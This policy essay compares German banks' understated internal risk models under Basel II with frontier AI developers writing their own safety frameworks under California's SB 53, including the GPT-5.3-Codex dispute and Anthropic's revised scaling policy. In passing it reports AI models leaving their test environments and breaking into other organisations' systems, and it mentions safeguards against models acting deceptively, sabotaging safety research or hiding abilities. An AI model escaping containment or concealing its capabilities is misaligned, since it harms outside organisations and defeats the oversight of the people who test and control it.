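The gap between required capital and actual losses was also wider under the advanced approach, which leaves more to the bank.

The errors were in new lending. Banks did not lower their default estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new system. But in 2009, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. They do not allege fraud. Modellers make many small choices, and a bank could make each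 of them in good faith and still end up with a model that understates the risk of its loans.

Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, and they did not weigh the understated risk against benefits such as extra lending. But selection bias should have worked against their finding. Banks started with the models that worked best, and a model could set a bank's capital only after the bank had used it for at least three years and satisfied its supervisor. The approved models should therefore have been more accurate than those still waiting for approval, but they were less accurate.

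Judging by the interest they charged, German banks did know their own risks, as they had argued. Their capital requirements were still inaccurate because an honest estimate cost the bank money.

### Firms know their own risks best: the developers

AI developers know their models better than outsiders do, but they know much less about the risk than banks did, because they have no records of catastrophes comparable to a bank's records of thousands of defaults. Anthropic told Governor Newsom in 2024 that experts' opinions on the subject were still "in flux".

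The clearest dispute so far over whether a developer followed its framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

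OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group.

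Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of working independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. On 10 February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

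The published accounts do not settle who was right about the wording, but OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests, judged the results and then explained what the rule had meant. Under Basel II, the supervisor had to be satisfied with a bank's method before the bank could use it. The dispute also shows how vague wording can protect a company under SB 53.

Outsiders were able to raise the complaint within days, however, because OpenAI had published both the framework and the report on the model. Banks' models were mostly confidential, and in January 2013 the Basel Committee found banks' public disclosures too poor for investors to tell how much of the variation reflected real risk. Behn and colleagues needed confidential records covering several years to find the pattern in Germany. On public disclosure, the kind of law the developers prefer is better than the one the banks got.

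Early detection is less useful if the law requires little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### Practice moves faster than rules

The banks were right that rules go out of date, but their own method, value-at-risk, also became outdated. They had presented it as more advanced than the official method, and the Committee accepted it in 1996. In October 2013 the Committee, rather than the banks, proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, which averages the losses on the worst days instead of only marking the point at which they begin.

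The developers' strongest premise is that AI safety rules go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced its first framework after 16 months and was rewriting the second 16 months later, while the Basel Committee took 16 years to replace its first accord. A legislature that had copied any developer's 2023 thresholds into law would probably have had to amend the law by now or enforce rules the developers had abandoned.

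Companies also change their frameworks for reasons unrelated to better science, such as competition. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, built on safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version dropped the clearest limit in the old policy, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

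Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly dropping commitments. Anthropic did publish the new policy, but the law would not have protected the pledge, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The law would also have let Anthropic remove the pledge from its compliance framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

Bank rules also adapt, but the bank has less say over the direction of the change. German banks had to check their credit models every year and correct them if the estimates did not match later defaults. Once supervisors had approved a model for a portfolio, the bank could not return that portfolio to the standard approach. In trading, poor backtesting results raise the multiplier on a bank's value-at-risk, and supervisors' multipliers ranged from 3 to 4.2 in the Committee's second test.

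A law on frontier models could partly copy this by requiring outside tests or stronger safeguards from a developer whose models turned out, after release, to have dangerous abilities that its own tests had missed. Developers would still choose their own tests, as they want to, but poor tests would have consequences before a catastrophe happened. Developers might respond by no longer looking for dangerous abilities after release, so the law would also need to guard against that.

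### Uneven rules harm competition

The Basel accords partly addressed this problem, because a common standard lets banks that operate internationally compete on equal terms. Internal models made those terms less equal, as the Basel Committee's 2013 results showed. The models also favoured banks that could afford them. According to Behn and colleagues, German banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not.

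The state laws on frontier models do not give large developers this advantage, since the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's concern about Chinese rivals is reasonable where a rule is expensive to follow, but it applies much less to SB 53, since several large developers already had the plans that the law requires.

Competition between developers has a clearer effect on their frameworks. Anthropic's new policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over its rivals, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause on relaxing its safeguards. Either provision may be sensible for one company, since a pause by a more careful developer may achieve little if a less careful one carries on. But if every developer adopted such provisions, the least careful company with a competitive model could set the level of caution for all of them.

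This is a reason for a common minimum that no company can lower. Anthropic used a similar argument for SB 53, but that law sets a common minimum for disclosure, while the competitive pressure is on the content of the safeguards. A minimum for content in one country would still not bind developers elsewhere. Bank supervisors dealt with the same problem by agreeing on an international minimum. No such agreement covers frontier models.

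### Where the comparison fails

Results eventually show whether a bank's forecasts were right. Backtesting can expose a bad trading model within a year, and a few years of defaults were enough to expose the German credit models. A developer's judgement that its model will not cause a catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because years without a catastrophe prove very little when the event is rare. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from results that a company's threshold was too lax, which weakens the developers' case for choosing their own thresholds. But the state could not learn from results that a prescriptive rule was wrong either, which supports the developers' warning about fixing such a rule too early.

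Lending to governments is banking's closest equivalent to this situation, and the banks' estimates differed most there. Developers do make smaller predictions that experience can test, such as whether users will get past a model's refusals or whether a model will stay inside its test environment. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A regulator that collected such predictions and their outcomes would have something like a backtest, though only for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe.

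Banks wanted relief from capital requirements that already bound them, and supervisors intended that relief to be small. In the German data, the average risk weight was 61.6% under the standard approach and would have been 59% under the new formula. Understated risk estimates then removed far more capital than supervisors had planned. But California required nothing specific of frontier developers before SB 53, so a company with a weak framework is no less constrained now than it was before the law. This difference is the strongest point in the developers' favor, and it applies fully to Anthropic's support for SB 53.

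It does not apply when a company wants a framework or another regime to replace something stronger, as OpenAI did when it backed a liability shield in Illinois and requested deemed compliance in California. These requests are much closer to what the banks asked for, as is any request for a federal law that would displace stricter state laws. Anthropic's 2024 proposal is in between, because the company asked legislators to drop a safety standard that was in a bill but not yet in any law.

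Supervisors examine a bank's model before the bank can use it to lower its capital requirement. No American state approves a developer's framework, and the EU's AI Office can only challenge one. This weakens the developers' case considerably, because German banks understated their risks even under closer supervision than any developer faces in the United States.

Supervisors of frontier AI would need rarer expertise than bank supervisors, but they would have far fewer documents to read because so few companies train frontier models. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and German supervisors had too few people to examine them all at once.

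A bank saves some capital whenever it lowers its risk estimate for a loan. A developer gains little from underrating a model that is far below or far above a threshold, but it can gain a great deal near the threshold, because a small difference in judgement decides whether it must add safeguards before release. German banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, so a regulator with limited staff should first check models that a developer has placed just below one of its own thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex was such a case, because OpenAI's finding on autonomy decided whether the extra safeguards applied. The finding is therefore worth checking, though this is not evidence that it was wrong.

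### Detection, and the order of the rules

Behn and colleagues, writing about banks, conclude that sophisticated rules can have "undesired effects if strategic misbehavior is difficult to detect", a condition that many industries meet. They draw on the economists Glaeser and Shleifer, who argue that a cruder rule can work better than a refined one when the state has trouble with enforcement. For frontier models, a cruder rule might require the same outside test of every model above a certain size, regardless of the result under its developer's framework. Such a test would miss some dangers that a good developer would find for itself, but a careless developer could not avoid it through the definitions in its own framework.

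The developers reply that nobody yet knows which test to require. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected rules to start flexible and become stricter as practice matured. Bank capital rules went the other way, from a flat charge to more discretion for banks, and supervisors then had to withdraw some of that discretion.

The Basel Committee was slow to limit banks' use of internal models. By the peak of the financial crisis, excessive variation in capital requirements had undermined the framework's credibility, according to *Variability in risk-weighted assets*, a paper published by the BIS. But the Committee did not consult on limits until 2016, nine years after banks began using internal credit models, and it did not agree until 2017 on a floor to limit how far those models could reduce a bank's total requirement.

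Legislators who accept Amodei's sequence would therefore do well to include the later, stricter stage in the first law and set a date for it. Illinois did this on a small scale with a 2026 law that requires audits from 2028. No state has yet set a date for deciding how dangerous a model may be.
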